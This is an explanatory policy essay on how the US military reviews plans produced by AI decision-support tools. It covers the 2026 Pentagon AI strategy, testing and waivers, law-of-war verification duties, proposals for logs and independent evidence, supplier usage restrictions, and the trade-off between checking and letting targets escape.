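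The 2023 text may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, but no new version appears to have been published by early December. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited operators' judgement. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter definitions, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". Tighter definitions would help only if they also specified when a tool that gives advice counts as part of a weapon.

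Trump's order also keeps commanders at every level "personally accountable" for their obligations, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026). That gives commanders a reason to want a check, but it doesn't provide the analyst or second source needed to carry one out.

### Speed and testing in the 2026 AI strategy

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, put speed first in its January AI strategy. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend. He listed testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board can therefore waive much of the Pentagon's testing policy, including Directive 3000.09, but there is no public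 record of whether it has waived any of it.

The strategy's measures of success include how quickly the department deploys AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, but not how many errors reviewers catch. The six published pages contain nothing about human judgement over the use of force, although the strategy also has classified annexes.

Hegseth wants operators to try new tools in the field and developers to hear back within days. That can reveal mistakes that a laboratory test would miss, such as a forecast that fails whenever fishing boats crowd a harbour. But operators can report only the mistakes they notice. If a tool wrongly clears a smuggler's ship and nobody searches it, the developers won't learn of the mistake.

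Hegseth also wants the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. That leaves time for some tests. If assessors examine 100 varied plans from a new model and find no unsound ones, they can be about 95% confident that its error rate on similar plans is below 3%. At ten minutes a plan, one person could do this in about 17 hours. Movement forecasts would take much longer to retest, because navies follow so few smugglers.

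The Department of War still doesn't appear to have published any results from the testing it promised for Agent Network in June.

On 14 October, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, released a survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, including tools for identifying targets and improving tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the Pentagon's six responsible-AI tenets. But four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

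Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The staffing figures are stronger evidence. The division that helps teach the whole department about responsible AI had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled three of the posts by February 2026. Alissa Czyz, who led the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a binding instruction. The Pentagon could therefore follow all its binding rules and still leave a planning tool unmonitored.

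### What the law requires of people

The law of armed conflict binds commanders whatever software they use, and they can't pass their duties under it to a program or its maker. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target isn't civilian. They must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't military. The United States hasn't ratified the treaty, but its law-of-war manual also requires feasible precautions.

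"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so faster tools could arguably make the duty more demanding. If software can fetch yesterday's satellite image of a building in seconds, it is hard to argue that looking at it wasn't feasible. A commander might reply that there was no time to look because the tool had found 300 other targets that day, but that is a reasonable answer only if the enemy, rather than the commander, set the pace of the fighting.

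However, the treaty doesn't say how many sources an officer must consult or whether they must come from outside the tool. Two officers could each believe they had verified a target, one by calling a patrol that could see it and the other by rereading the tool's summary. A court or an inquiry might reject the second officer's view, but too late to protect the people in the building.

Intercepting a ship in peacetime usually falls under different rules, because a boarding isn't normally an attack. On the high seas, a warship's crew can generally board a foreign merchant ship without permission only if they reasonably suspect one of a few things, such as that it is involved in piracy or the slave trade, or that it has no nationality. Weapons smuggling isn't one of these grounds, so to board the cargo ship from the earlier examples, the navy would normally need consent from the ship's country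 of registration or another legal basis, such as a UN Security Council resolution.

Asking for consent could also be a real check, because the country can refuse permission and its registry provides evidence from outside the platform. The registry might show, for example, that the ship changed its name last month, which the tool had missed. The check works only if the navy sends the details that identify the ship, and not just the tool's conclusion that it is a smuggler.

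### Testing the proposals against known failures

CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* makes the most practical set of proposals. It recommends limits on where each tool may be used, qualifications for operators, continuing certification of the tools, and responsible-AI officers in military units, each of which would address a different kind of failure.

Limits on use would stop people from relying on a tool for a task it hasn't been tested on. A navy could allow a forecasting model for merchant ships on ordinary voyages but not for ships that have switched off their transmitters. Officers would then not take the model's accuracy on container ships as evidence that it can predict what smugglers will do. A written limit is easy to forget on a night watch, so it would be better for the software to withhold its percentages once a ship's transmitter is off. Even then, the limit wouldn't catch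 a wrong fact within the permitted task, such as a false cargo report about a ship with its transmitter on.

Better-qualified operators might catch mistakes like the Air Force software's proposal to use an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. Experiments on training have had mixed results, so attending a course isn't enough to show that an operator can catch such mistakes. A qualifying test should contain planted errors of the kinds the tool makes, and enough of them that an operator is unlikely to pass by luck. An operator who catches only half of all errors has a 19% chance of finding at least four out of five, but less than a 1% chance of finding at least 16 out of 20. Such a test still can't prepare operators to spot errors that the screen doesn't reveal.

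Continuing certification would show whether a tool still works as well after a change such as the Pentagon's replacement of Anthropic's model. CSET wants units to share performance figures with data scientists, operations analysts and testing experts, so that these specialists can spot changes in performance. The figures have to include errors discovered after review, or a tool whose reviewers approve everything will look perfect.

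The responsible-AI officers would work like the safety officers who already handle accident reports in the armed services. They would pass on new information, record the software's flaws and users' mistakes, and report incidents to a higher authority. In 2003, such an officer might have told Patriot crews about the misclassifications found in earlier tests.

Incident reports work best against errors that recur, and they won't help the first crew harmed by a new kind of error. They also depend on officers being able to report bad news safely. A captain whose commander has just been praised for doubling the number of targets may hesitate to report that a tenth of them were wrong.

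The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that AI tools should support, not replace, the judgement of those who must apply the law, and that people need enough time and information to question a tool's output. This addresses the hasty approvals that Israeli officers described in Gaza more directly than any software test would. But "enough time" is hard to enforce, because even if a commander requires five minutes per target, a tired officer can spend all five looking at the same summary.

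### Logs, and evidence from outside the tool

A useful log would record what the officer saw, how old each report was, which sources the officer opened, and what the officer changed and why. Investigators could then tell whether anyone had looked at the raw radar picture, and trainers could see which warnings people habitually ignore. Without a log, investigators have to rely on memories of a decision that may have taken a minute.

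The Pentagon already requires something similar for computer code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes guidance, in effect from 8 September 2026, that treats AI-written code as "unverified input". A human must review and approve AI-generated changes that affect security or safety, and software teams must record the models and versions they used. There doesn't appear to be a published equivalent for AI-written interception plans, so an officer who uses AI to decide which ship a patrol boat should chase has less clear review duties than a programmer who uses it to change the safety-critical code in the boat's engine controls.

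Logs can also mislead, because people change their behaviour when they know what someone is counting. If a command requires reviewers to open two sources, some will open them without reading them. Checks would be harder to fake if the software required the reviewer to enter one piece of evidence from outside the platform before a plan could go forward. For the cargo ship, this might be the name that an aircraft crew read on the stern. A reviewer could still type "confirmed by aircraft" when no aircraft had flown, but the command could compare the entry with the flight records.

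This requirement would have helped with some past failures more than others. It might have stopped the report on the Chinese ship earlier, because the chatbot had got the cargo wrong and nobody could have entered outside evidence for it. It could also have helped to prevent the strike on the school in Minab. It would have done little about the infrared sensor plan, which was unsuitable even though the facts about the target may all have been right. An expert in the weapon would have been more useful there than another source.

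Congress could make such requirements harder to set aside by writing them into law, because Hegseth's board can waive only those that aren't set by statute. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, by Annett and Giordano, discusses the provisions on AI oversight and model assessment in both the House and Senate versions of the defence bill for fiscal year 2026. Mandatory model assessments would help to show how often a tool fails. Congress would also have to require tests of operators using the tool, and ask the Pentagon for the results, to find out how often people catch the failures.

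### What suppliers can and can't restrict

Companies can also set conditions on how armed forces use their models. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over such conditions in February 2026. Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and it argued that current AI wasn't reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose and held that the government, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations the armed forces carry out.

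The Pentagon has since applied its position more generally. Its January strategy had already ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services within 180 days. In May the department signed agreements with seven companies to use their AI on classified networks, according to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* (2026). Anthropic wasn't among them. Trump's June order goes further by directing agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with the administration's policy, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

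Neither side's terms would have required an independent check of a plan that an officer approves. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) recounts that US Central Command used Claude through Maven during the war against Iran. People made the final decisions there, so a ban on fully autonomous weapons didn't determine how carefully they had to review what they approved.

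TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) connects Palantir's growing emphasis on protecting civilians to the challenge the company faces in a divided Washington. Despite the commercial motive, software that warns a planner about a nearby school could save lives if its map is up to date. But a warning from the platform used for planning isn't an independent check, and planners who come to expect warnings may take the lack of one as proof that no school is there. Buyers should ask how many known schools and hospitals the software missed in testing.

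### What governments mean by "human control"

The Pentagon told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Bloomberg had reviewed a new edition of the US military's targeting doctrine, approved in April without public disclosure. The doctrine says humans currently initiate actions, but it anticipates systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't provide them.

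Monitoring is harder than initiating. Nothing happens while an officer hesitates to order a boarding. But if the software starts the boarding and the officer may stop it, the boarding goes ahead during any delay, and a distracted officer has in effect approved the plan.

International statements also leave open how closely humans must check AI plans. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. China's account used the phrase "always under human control". Neither wording requires more than approval, since an officer who clicks "accept" after ten seconds is involved in the decision and arguably controls it.

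The United States launched a more specific text in 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China hasn't. The declaration covers decision-support tools as well as weapons, and it asks states to train the people who use or approve military AI in order to reduce automation bias. Such training addresses the problem more directly than a promise of human control does. But the declaration isn't binding, and a state could follow it without requiring evidence from a second source.

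Governments would have to agree on different wording to require an independent check. For example, they could promise that before any use of force, a person with the power to refuse it will check the facts about the target against evidence that the AI neither supplied nor interpreted. Rivals could hardly verify this in each other's command posts, but each could write the promise into its own orders, so that an officer who skipped the check would be breaking a rule.

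### When checking lets the target escape

The main objection to all of this is that checks take time. While an analyst looks for a second source, a missile launcher may drive away or fire. Hegseth made a version of this argument in a September memo on defences against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, and anyone who rejects a request must give a signed explanation. Recording the reasons for a refusal is sensible, but if only refusals need a signed explanation, a busy official has one more reason to approve.

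The objection is right that checking has a downside, and a navy can estimate it. Suppose a tool proposes 100 interceptions, and ten are of innocent ships. A check prevents eight of the ten mistaken interceptions, but the delay lets 15% of the 90 smugglers escape, or between 13 and 14. The check is worthwhile if stopping an innocent ship is at least 1.7 times as bad as letting a smuggler escape. That may not be true if the patrol only plans a polite boarding, but it surely is if the patrol is going to open fire.

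The case for a check weakens as the tool improves or the check gets worse. If only three of the 100 ships are innocent and the check catches 40% of them, the check is worthwhile only if stopping an innocent ship is at least about 12 times as bad as losing a smuggler. A slow check that rarely catches anything is therefore hard to defend, even when lives are at stake. It may be right to replace it with a better one, but a commander can't judge that without knowing how often the tool is wrong and how often reviewers notice.

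Often the check needn't delay anything. In the earlier example, the patrol vessel had an hour and a half to spare. It could also set out at once while checking continued, because it could be recalled at any time before the boarding. The rule would then let the patrol sail on the tool's output alone but require somebody to confirm the ship's identity before boarding. Decisions about fixed sites such as buildings rarely need to be hurried, since the sites will still be there after another check.

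For targets that really will be gone in minutes, a force can do much of the checking in advance, by mapping the schools and hospitals near likely launch sites and deciding which sightings would be enough to justify a strike. It also has to keep that work up to date, which staff apparently failed to do for the school in Minab.
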